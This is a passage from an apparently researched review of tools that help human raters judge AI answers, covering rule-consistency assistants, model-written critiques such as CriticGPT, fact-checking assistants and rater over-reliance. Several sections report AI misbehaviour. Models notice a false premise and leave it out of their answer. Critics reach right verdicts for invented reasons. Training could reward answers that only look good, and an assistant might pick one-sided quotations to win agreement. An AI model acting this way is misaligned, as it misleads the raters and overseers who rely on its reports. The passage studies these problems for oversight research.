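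Some of the other four results are more informative than others. People changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with consistency, and no axiom had a higher rate, but the experiment produced only seven conflicts with its opposite, too few for a useful comparison. Branch independence had only eight conflicts with its opposite, though it does pass the test under Nielsen and Rehbeck's original method. The evidence on independence is much firmer, because Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people on that axiom alone. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts with it, and changed them to fit its opposite in 31% of conflicts with the opposite. Without that comparison, the first figure would have looked like evidence that nearly a third of violations were mistakes.

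Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people in the United States, testing only independence of irrelevant alternatives. The main result held, but the effect was far smaller. On average, people who had accepted and broken the axiom corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory experiment, the figures on the same measure were 71% and 17%.

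Many of the online participants may not have understood the rules they accepted. Of these participants, 78% accepted the axiom and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% must have accepted both, even though the two rules require contrary choices. Bayle and colleagues suggest that online participants pay less attention. If so, the online figures are probably a better guide to hurried rating work than figures from a supervised laboratory.

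### Savage, Allais and the argument from authority

Economists were arguing about such corrections long before anyone ran these experiments. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage two problems of roughly this form:

- Choose between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
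- Choose between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million.

Many people take the certain 100 million in the first problem and the chance of 500 million in the second. These choices break independence, which becomes clear if each problem is treated as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you choose, 100 million in the first problem and nothing in the second, so they give no reason to favour either option. On tickets 1 to 11, the two problems are identical. One option pays 100 million on all eleven, and the other pays 500 million on ten and nothing on the last.

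Savage made the inconsistent choices, thought about them and changed his mind, writing that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. Mongin (2019) emphasizes in *The Allais paradox* that Allais was making a claim about how a rational person should choose, not just reporting that real people choose differently.

Early experiments had mixed results. In *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (1968), MacCrimmon discussed participants' violations with them and let them change their answers. They often corrected themselves, notably on transitivity, but talking with an expert puts some pressure on people to agree. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people written arguments about their choices in problems like Allais's. Many kept the choices that broke the rules, though the group was small and no money was at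 stake.

Humphrey and Kruse (2024), whom Bayle and colleagues cite for the same conclusion, repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. Those who had broken the principle read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Sixty people broke the principle before reading, and 61 did afterwards.

That total stayed stable because 32 of the 60 people who had broken the principle switched to obeying it, while 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to breaking it. If the researchers had given only the argument for the principle, and the people who already obeyed it had not switched, violations would have fallen from 41% to 19% and the experiment would have seemed to prove Savage right. The switching may not have been mere deference, because Kruse found in separate experiments that people switched about as often when they read both arguments.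 Still, an assistant that argues only for consistency would reveal only the switches toward it.

### Reviewing every choice

Nielsen and Rehbeck gave no explicit arguments, which should reduce the pressure. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspect that the design still favoured the axioms, because a sensible rule looks better beside an absurd opposite and nothing on the screen suggested a reason to break it. In their own experiment in Bonn, they removed the opposites and called the rules "choice assistants". Participants reviewed all their choices relevant to an axiom together, including those that did not conflict with it.

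The researchers also picked gambles that a person might have a reason to choose in violation of an axiom. In this pair, a single random draw determines what both gambles pay:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Each gamble offers a 20% chance of €30. The first also has a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% for the second, so the first dominates and is worth 36 cents more on average. But someone who takes the first has a 20% chance of winning nothing and learning that the second would have paid €30. If she takes the second, the most she can miss out on is €21. Someone who hates that kind of regret could choose the second gamble even knowing that the first dominates it.

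Herweg and colleagues tested four axioms, leaving out independence and irrelevant alternatives. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting and obeying the axiom, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. The exception was dominance, where mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common.

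Much of this apparent reversal of Nielsen and Rehbeck's finding comes from whom each team counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied people who broke a rule they had accepted. Herweg and colleagues also included people who had declined the rule from the start, and who could be classed as "intentional" violators without changing anything. In about 71% of the intentional violations, the person had rejected the rule both before and after the review. When Herweg and colleagues left out everyone who had initially declined the rule, the intentional share fell by roughly 30 percentage points for each rule, for example from 73% to 43% for transitivity. A tool that shows raters conflicts with rules they have endorsed deals with the narrower group who accepted the rule at the start.

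Regret probably explains little of the result. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same gambles in a format that did not show how the payouts lined up, so they could not see what they might miss by choosing one gamble over another. For transitivity, consistency and branch independence, 71% to 87% of the classifiable violations were still intentional, much as before.

### Rejecting a rule or failing to see the conflict

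People who correct some violations may keep others because they have considered the rule and do not want it, at least in that case. Bayle and colleagues favour this explanation for violations of independence, because it fits the long record of people who hear the argument for the rule and keep their choices. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who scored above average on a test of reflective thinking were less likely to change their choices to fit independence. They dropped the rule in 30% of conflicts and changed their choices in 27%, while those who scored below average dropped it in 17% and changed their choices in 36%.

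The other explanation is that some conflicts are too hard to see. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involve mixing gambles together, and people in the laboratory left 41–49% of conflicts with these axioms unresolved, compared with 13–19% for the three simpler axioms. Anyone who rejected independence on reflection could have dropped it with a click, but people left the conflict unresolved about three times as often as they dropped the axiom. Online, people who did better on questions about the instructions were less likely to leave a conflict unresolved. Complexity fits the dominance results better than a principled objection to better odds would, but it doesn't account for everything, since people also often broke consistency, the simplest axiom.

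These explanations call for different tools. Suppose a rater accepts the rule that the shorter of two accurate answers is better, but chooses the longer answer to a question about the side effects of chemotherapy. If she stands by that choice, the rule may need an exception for frightened patients, and a tool that only lets her correct the choice will miss this. She may also want to keep both the rule and the choice, in which case the tool should record her reason and stop asking about the conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that a person whose general rule conflicts with her judgment about one case need not give up either. Software for reflective equilibrium, covered in a later section, builds on the idea that rules and judgments can each be revised in light of the other.

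If she has not understood the conflict, her leaving it alone is not evidence of her preferences. The tool could check by giving her a new pair of answers and asking which one the rule favours. It could also present the conflict differently. In the Bonn experiment, 52% of people broke dominance at least once when the screen showed how the payouts lined up, but none of the 112 people did so when each gamble's prizes appeared in order of size. No format prevents violations in every case, though. Nielsen and Rehbeck also used a simple list of prizes and probabilities, and with their gambles, 85% of the people who had accepted dominance broke it. Bayle and colleagues warn that for the harder rules, feedback may not be enough for people to recognise a violation.

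When a rater looks at a conflict and changes nothing, the tool can't distinguish whether she was confused about the rule or had already decided against it. Explaining the rule again helps if she was confused, but otherwise it is another attempt to persuade her. It would be safer for the tool to ask whether she wants an explanation, and to include the best case for breaking the rule as well as the case for keeping it.

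A developer also needs to know how often raters change their minds unprompted, as participants did on contested cases in the kidney experiments. The tool could sometimes ask a rater to review choices that do not conflict, as Herweg and colleagues did. If she revises those as often as the conflicting ones, the tool is not helping her find mistakes.

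## Model-written critiques for human raters

A rater can also learn that she has misjudged an answer when someone shows her a flaw she missed, and checking an alleged flaw is usually easier than finding one. Since 2022, researchers have trained language models to write *critiques*, short statements of what is wrong with an answer.

### Learning to criticise from raters

The work began at OpenAI with *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). Raters wrote summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, then wrote down the flaws in a model's summaries. The researchers trained a single model to imitate both kinds of writing and to predict whether a summary has any flaw and whether a given critique is valid and helpful. In one example, a summary gives a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the kingdom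 is in the video game Minecraft.

In the main experiment, raters wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could and rated it from 1 to 7. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could copy with a click and then edit. Raters found flaws in 78% of model-written summaries with this help and in 54% without it. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9, and raters took about the same time per critique.

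Some of the extra flaws were trivial. The researchers made the model write a critique even when the summary was perfect, and the largest increase was in minor criticisms. In a random sample they published, one summary received five critiques, all about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals". Two of the five proposed a wrong correction.

Raters also reported more flaws when they saw more critiques from the model. In an earlier test, raters wrote 0.74 critiques per summary on their own, 1.06 when they saw four from the model and 1.31 when they saw eight. The number of critiques shown may therefore change a summary's rating, even though it has nothing to do with the summary's quality.

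Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used, but this doesn't show whether they checked them. They may have accepted them without much thought, but they could also ignore a critique they thought was wrong instead of editing it. They evidently ignored most critiques, since they saw up to eight and submitted fewer than two on average.

Summaries with known flaws give better evidence. Saunders and colleagues had raters write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw, and describe the flaw. Other raters then found it 45% of the time with model-written critiques and 27% of the time without them. The critiques improved accuracy, but raters who had them still missed more than half of the flaws.

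The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the other raters' critiques were valid. They accepted 71% of the critiques written with help and 73% of those written without it. Raters wrote more critiques when they had help. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

### Inserted bugs and invented ones

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to computer code. They trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF instead of imitation:

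1. A rater edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if she had caught it in a review. She tries to pick one that an existing critic misses at least once in three attempts.
2. The same rater compares several critiques of the altered code. She notes whether each one mentions her bug, invents a problem or complains about something unimportant.
3. The researchers train a reward model to predict these ratings, then train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

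The inserted bug gives the rater something definite to look for in step 2. Raters agreed more about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted to criticise code both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the group whose ratings trained ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own, so the researchers also used naturally occurring bugs that earlier raters had caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time on these natural bugs.

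A critic that makes more complaints is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. For each piece of code, their search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

Suppose a critique with two complaints scores 1.0 and a critique with five scores 0.4. Adding $\lambda = 0.1$ per complaint gives totals of 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique ranks higher. With $\lambda = 0.3$ the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one ranks higher. The researchers did not know which value of $\lambda$ would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to collect ratings and train a model again for each value.

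They also had raters start from CriticGPT's critique and revise it. The results on code with known bugs were roughly as follows:

| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious problems | Invented problems and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most |
| Rater revising CriticGPT's critique | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

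The raters mainly deleted bad comments, though they missed some, and seldom added new ones. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledges that raters sometimes make mistakes after seeing invented bugs, but does not report how often. The next section covers this kind of over-reliance.

### Answers that raters had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked "flawless", and it found hundreds of errors. Most of the answers did not involve code, so CriticGPT had not been trained to critique them. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second rater scored "flawless" answers without critiques, only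 6% received similarly low ratings.

This is the closest that critiques have come to correcting people's past judgments, but the comparison overstates how much they changed people's minds. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a separate set of "flawless" answers. Suppose a second rater would mark down 6 of every 100 such answers without help. If the critic flags 25, including all six, then 24% of the flagged answers would get low ratings even if nobody read the critiques. A fairer test would have people rate the flagged answers again, some with the critique and some without.

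Even if selection explains the whole difference, the critic is still useful for deciding which old ratings to check. A reviewer who checks the answers it flags finds four times as many serious problems per answer as one who picks answers at random, but three-quarters of her reviews lead to no substantial change.

Nobody asked the original raters to reconsider, so the experiment can't show whether they would have agreed they had made a mistake. It also started with answers that already had top marks, so ratings could only go down. A rater who is too harsh needs an assistant that goes through her low ratings and points out merits she overlooked.

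### Choosing the better answer

Critiques can lower ratings without improving them. If they take one point off every answer, a reward model trained on comparisons learns what it would have learned without them, because only the differences between scores matter. Critiques help if they lower the worse answer's score more. Suppose a rater would give answer A a 6 and answer B, which is worse, a 5. If the critic reports two misspellings in A but misses a false date in B, the rater may lower A's score to 4 and choose B, even though every critique she read was true.

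Saunders and colleagues first tried to test whether critiques help people choose between answers. They treated the combined judgment of five unassisted raters as correct and measured whether critiques brought one rater's choices closer to it. Human-written critiques did, but the improvement from model-written ones was too small to distinguish from noise, and the researchers dropped the experiment. Their standard may also have undervalued good critiques, because if all five raters had missed a flaw, someone who learned of it from a critique and chose correctly would have been marked wrong.

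McAleese and colleagues had a better standard, because they could run code to see whether it worked. They collected pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one that passed its tests and one that failed. Raters had 20 minutes to pick the working solution without running either. Seeing a critique of each solution did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing time, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve the problems, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique.

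In both studies, critiques helped people find more flaws, but neither study showed that people became better at picking the right answer. The critics were early models, and newer ones might well do better on the same tests.

### Detecting a flaw and stating it

A critic can help only with flaws it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model could detect more than it stated. They had it write two summaries and choose the one it thought less likely to have a flaw. Separately, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged how serious and valid each critique was, and the researchers chose the summary with the less serious problem. The model's direct choices were better on average, so it was detecting something its critiques left out. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between the two methods did not shrink.

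The model might have lacked a specific list of errors and instead, for example, recognised a careless rater's writing style without knowing what was wrong with the summary. The gap was reversed on simple addition, probably because the method used a perfect check of the critiques, which gave them an advantage over the model's direct choices. McAleese and colleagues also trained separate models to detect whether someone had inserted a bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, CriticGPT still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

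Newer models that reason at length before answering sometimes notice a problem in a question but don't mention it in their answer. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, a 2025 study of how models handle faulty questions, DeepSeek-R1 received a problem with contradictory figures for how much yarn someone had used. While reasoning, it noticed the contradiction, but it chose an interpretation and answered without mentioning the problem. *RPCBench* (2026) measured how often this happened in seven models asked to make recommendations in response to requests with false premises. When a model identified the false premise in its reasoning, it left this out of the final answer 27% of the time, and 73% of the time for one type of error. A rater who saw only the answer would not know that the model had noticed the false premise.

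The gap matters most when the same model writes and criticises the answers. Suppose 100 answers are flawed, and the critic can explain the flaw in 60 of them. Raters who rely on its critiques reject those 60 and approve the other 40. RLHF then discourages the flaws the critic explains and rewards those it either doesn't detect or detects but doesn't explain. Saunders and colleagues warn that training on such ratings could produce answers that look good to people but aren't.

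Some evidence suggests that models and their own critics miss some of the same errors. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tested models on finding errors in reasoning about audio, and only two of its critics were better at judging their own reasoning than other models'. A critic from a different developer might help, but models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using one model to check another's economic theory, warns that a faulty step both models accept would go unnoticed.

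### Right verdict, wrong reason

Much of the later research grades critics without measuring how they affect raters. This work has shown that a critic can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions to problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and other subjects, with errors marked by experts. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o distinguished correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but was worse at identifying the error.

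The hardest cases were arguments that correctly judged whether a program worked but used faulty reasoning. The best of eight models from 2024 and 2025 identified the fault in only 40% of these arguments. Human experts did so 26% of the time, and their low agreement suggests that some faults were open to dispute. A rater who trusted such an argument might give the right score but come to believe something false about the program.

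A similar problem appears when critics review agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had three experienced data scientists check model-written critiques of agents doing customer service and data analysis. The experts marked each critique as correct, as a real error badly explained, or as a false alarm. About 88% of the strongest critic's critiques pointed to a real error, but only about 65% also explained it correctly. The experts reviewed only tasks in which a critic had flagged something, so these figures don't show how many errors the critics missed.

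Critics may also object to everything they review. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), five models reviewed claims that each contained a known flaw, and they always found something to criticise. One of the researchers read 100 of these reviews and found that 44 identified the known flaw and 56 raised a different concern. A rater who sees an objection every time can't use its presence to tell whether the answer is bad, so she has to judge the objection itself.

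### Critics in current training

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain how training can produce right verdicts with false reasons. Their critic reads a mathematical proof, lists its problems and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the main reward was

$$R = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s'$ is the critic's score and $s$ is an expert's. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it leaves out a case. A critic that gives 0.5 and complains about an imaginary algebra mistake gets the full reward of 1.

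To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model to judge whether the problems in a critique were real and justified the score. They multiplied the critic's reward by this model's rating, so a critique built on an imaginary mistake could earn nothing. The critiques' average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second model supplied these ratings, so they would not reveal mistakes that the two models shared.

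Shao and colleagues generated several critiques of each proof so that the people labelling proofs could check possible errors instead of searching for them. Later, models also checked the critiques, and they did all the labelling in the last two rounds of training. A proof received full marks if repeated attempts found no valid problem. The researchers report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but under this rule a flawed proof also gets full marks if the critic never finds its flaws.

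Other projects train critics by how their critiques affect another model's answers. *Critique-RL* (2025) bases the critic's reward on whether another model's answer is correct before and after it receives feedback. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from a model that solved 40% of a set of competition problems raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75%. Neither result shows that the same critiques would help a person, who may not be able to correct an answer or recognise a bad suggestion. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) instead compares critiques with errors experts marked, checks whether the critiques invent errors, and uses the same comparison as a training reward.

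For critiques that people read, OpenAI has come to put fewer false alarms ahead of finding every bug. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical deployment. Their newer reviewer can read a whole code repository and run programs. They want it to comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

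$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

If catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20, a comment is worth making when it has at least a 31% chance of being right. If a false alarm wastes 100 minutes instead of 20, the threshold rises to 66%. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from the automated checks used in training, where no person has to read them. RLHF raters fall between these cases, because they read the critiques and their ratings then train a model. A false alarm can waste their time and also lead to a wrong label.

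Programmers changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments, compared with 46% for proposed changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding system, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. As the reviewer's computing time decreased, its ability to find known bugs also fell faster on Codex's code than on code written by people. Both results could occur because the reviewer and Codex miss the same mistakes, though the two kinds of code may differ in other ways. Programmers may also accept harmless suggestions that fix nothing, so the share of comments acted on doesn't measure accuracy.

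### Judging one allegation at a time

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use critiques when nobody can check a whole answer. A critic must claim a specific error and give evidence that someone can check without checking the rest of the answer, such as a counterexample to one step of a proof. Other models judge the claim, and people decide when those models disagree. The answer stands if no claim of error is upheld.

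Checking an error that the critic has demonstrated asks less of a rater than scoring an entire proof, and it discards vague complaints. But an answer that survives is not necessarily correct, since a better critic might have found a flaw. The method also requires errors that can be demonstrated, and many of the judgments raters make don't involve any. If the critic says that a condolence message is too formal, no counterexample can show whether it is. Saunders and colleagues suggest that critiques could still help with such judgments by letting each rater pick out the objections she cares about. She would then be applying her own standards, but still choosing from a list that the critic wrote.

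## A fact-checking assistant and the form its help takes

A rater who reads a critique such as CriticGPT's may believe there is an error when there is none. An assistant could instead give her the material she needs to decide for herself. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared these kinds of help at Google DeepMind. They built one fact-checking assistant and showed different parts of its output to different groups of raters.

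### How the assistant reaches a verdict

The researchers collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, would be "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. The raters in the experiments came from an online recruitment site and had no special training in fact-checking, but they could search the web.

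The assistant is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks that people had written. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It selects quotations from the results, and software confirms that they are word for word.
4. It explains what the quotations imply about each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

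The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33 on average. They took the most common verdict as the assistant's answer and the share of runs with that verdict as its confidence. For example, if the assistant judges a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 runs, its answer is "accurate" with 61% confidence. This confidence was a fairly good guide to how often the assistant was right.

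### Sending the doubtful cases to people

The assistant was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for a single rater working without it and 80.6% for the majority of several raters. The researchers raised accuracy to 89.3% by accepting the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using the human majority otherwise.

This rule sent 280 sentences to people, about 15% of the total. On those sentences, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3% of the time. People therefore got about 30 more sentences right than the assistant, which accounts for the whole gain of 1.6 percentage points. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

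The gain from combining people with AI was much smaller in a later project that shares a lead author. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) applied similar rules to questions on topics including science, long documents and deceptive behaviour. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% alone and 69.3% in combination with people. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The rules could not pick out those questions, because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

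### Ten groups of raters

Jain and colleagues next asked whether the assistant could help people with the 280 sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw some part of the assistant's output.

| What the raters saw | Accuracy of a single rater |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% |
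| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| Six different mixtures that included the assistant's reasoning, verdict or confidence | Slightly higher than with no help |
| Two complete fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that was significantly better than no help. They were also significantly better than the opposing fact-checks and a verdict shown with its confidence. Their lead over the remaining forms could be due to chance.

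### Computing over-reliance

The averages don't show why the fuller versions failed to help. To find out, Jain and colleagues sorted the 280 sentences by whether the assistant's verdict was right, which gives about 169 right and 111 wrong. They then compared raters with and without help in each part. A fall in accuracy in the second part is their measure of over-reliance:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \text{accuracy without help} - \text{accuracy with help}$$

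where both figures cover only the sentences that the assistant got wrong.

| What the raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. If $x$ is the missing accuracy, then $0.605 \times 86 + 0.395 \times x = 69.8$, so $x$ is about 45. Reasoning and verdicts together raised accuracy by about 15 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. Quotations raised accuracy by only 8 points when the assistant was right, but did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

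Raters relied too much on the verdicts despite several warnings that the assistant could be wrong. Showing them the assistant's confidence didn't prevent this, though it was never above 62% for these sentences. A verdict with a confidence level but no reasoning also significantly reduced raters' accuracy on the assistant's mistakes. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, reduced it by amounts that could be due to chance.

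Which form of help looks best depends on how often the assistant is right. If the rates in the table held for any set of sentences, the version with verdicts would do better than quotations alone whenever the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. The assistant was right on 87.7% of the full set, so a developer who compared the two versions on a random sample could choose the one that makes raters miss more of the assistant's mistakes.

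The method can also miss over-reliance, because each group contained different people. Suppose that, in 100 ratings of sentences the assistant got wrong, the quotations mislead ten raters who would have been right and help twelve who would have been wrong to answer correctly. Accuracy rises by two points, so the calculation shows no over-reliance. Counting the ten would require each rater to judge the sentence both before and after seeing the help.

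### Why quotations misled people less

An assistant can find the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose it is checking the claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge had the world's longest steel arch when it opened in 1932. It quotes one page that gives the opening date and another that describes a slightly longer arch, completed in New Jersey in 1931, but it overlooks the second page and calls the claim accurate. A rater who sees only the quotations has to compare them and may notice that the claim is false. If she also sees the verdict and a fluent argument for it, she has less reason to compare the quotations herself.

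Jain and colleagues likewise suggest that quotations made raters do more of the thinking. Raters who saw quotations spent longer on each sentence than raters without help. But extra time isn't enough by itself, since raters who saw only search results took the longest and did hardly any better than those without help.

The assistant still chooses what to quote. The quotations raters saw came from a run that had reached the assistant's final verdict, so they could have favored that verdict even when raters didn't see the verdict itself. Any such bias did no visible harm in this experiment. But the software only confirmed that the quotations were genuine, and genuine quotations can be one-sided. An assistant trained to make raters agree with it might learn to choose quotations that favor its verdict.

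*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar contrast when people checked AI-generated answers against a source document. Relevant passages and model-written explanations both made people faster, but the explanations also made them rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. For difficult checks, people may do even better with the whole document than with selected passages.

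However, the evidence on explanations is mixed. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people decided whether to accept a model's verdict on a claim and could click to reveal two passages of evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the experiment, reports that adding an explanation did not increase over-reliance. Some participants used the passages to catch explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Since the task was to accept or decline a verdict, the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have helped.

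### Practice and the 91.3% result

Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool of raters, when many had more experience with the task. The accuracy of a single unaided rater on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly higher than the earlier raters had achieved with quotations. Quotations now made no significant difference, and showing raters everything, including the assistant's verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

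To collect enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers repeated the test of search results and quotations and invited everyone from the earlier rounds to take part. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought combined accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, the study's best result. The researchers compare this with 89.3% from the first round, but the people in that round had less practice. In the final round, combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations, so practice may explain half or more of the two-point gain.

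In a separate test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. With this bonus, unaided raters did better on the sentences the assistant had got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but the bonus didn't reduce over-reliance among raters who saw reasoning and verdicts.

### Research that begins with an answer

An overseer often knows the model's answer before she starts checking it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this situation in two experiments. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always. It answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly.

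In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. After talking to a chatbot, they were right 71% of the time, less often than if they had copied its answers. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both options. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they moved less toward the chatbot's answer and were right more often when it was wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it is weaker evidence.

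People overcame a wrong answer from the chatbot in 72 conversations. In 40 of these, they caught it contradicting itself, worked out the right option from its replies, or did both. In another 20, the chatbot argued for the right option this time. Looking for contradictions would not expose a mistake that a model makes consistently.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. They all saw GPT-4's answer and argument before starting. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check the answer.

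The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it, and in the first wave of 67 participants they did significantly worse. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. One published list gives a point medium priority because the AI "seems confident about this", even though the research was supposed to find confident mistakes.

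Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant might confirm one correct detail in the answer and then trust its conclusion more. But the questions were hard, and some sources may have misled people who had no prior view.

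Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, whose scores clustered around 74%, close to what copying GPT-4 would have earned them. Ten people are too few to establish that seeing the answer held the best researchers back. Comparing a larger group without AI answers with the main participants on the questions GPT-4 got wrong could separate the effect of confirmation bias from that of misleading sources.

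### Arguments for and against each option

An assistant can also set out the arguments for several options without recommending one. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this approach with 450 people in Germany, who reported illegal posts in a simulated social media feed. For each post, they had to choose the legal provision it broke, such as the ban on inciting hatred. One group worked without an assistant, another saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against various provisions. Each person in the two assisted groups reported one post on which the assistant was right and one on which the researchers had made it wrong.

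| Kind of help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

On these figures, arguments for and against give better results overall if the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. The true threshold could be lower, because the difference in the first column may be due to chance. The benefit was largest when the AI favoured a provision close to the right one, which was also the kind of mistake that misled people most.

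When the AI was wrong, the researchers gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments than its rivals, and people still resisted it more often than those given a single suggestion did. However, many of the other provisions had only minimal or placeholder text, so the screen differed from what a working system would show. The main comparison was also between two kinds of help, so it didn't measure whether either group did better than people working alone.

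Participants had to explain their reports in writing, and neither assistant improved these explanations, so better choices of provision didn't come with better explanations. This matters for a tool that looks for conflicts between a rater's scores and her written reasons, because help with her scores may leave her reasons unchanged.

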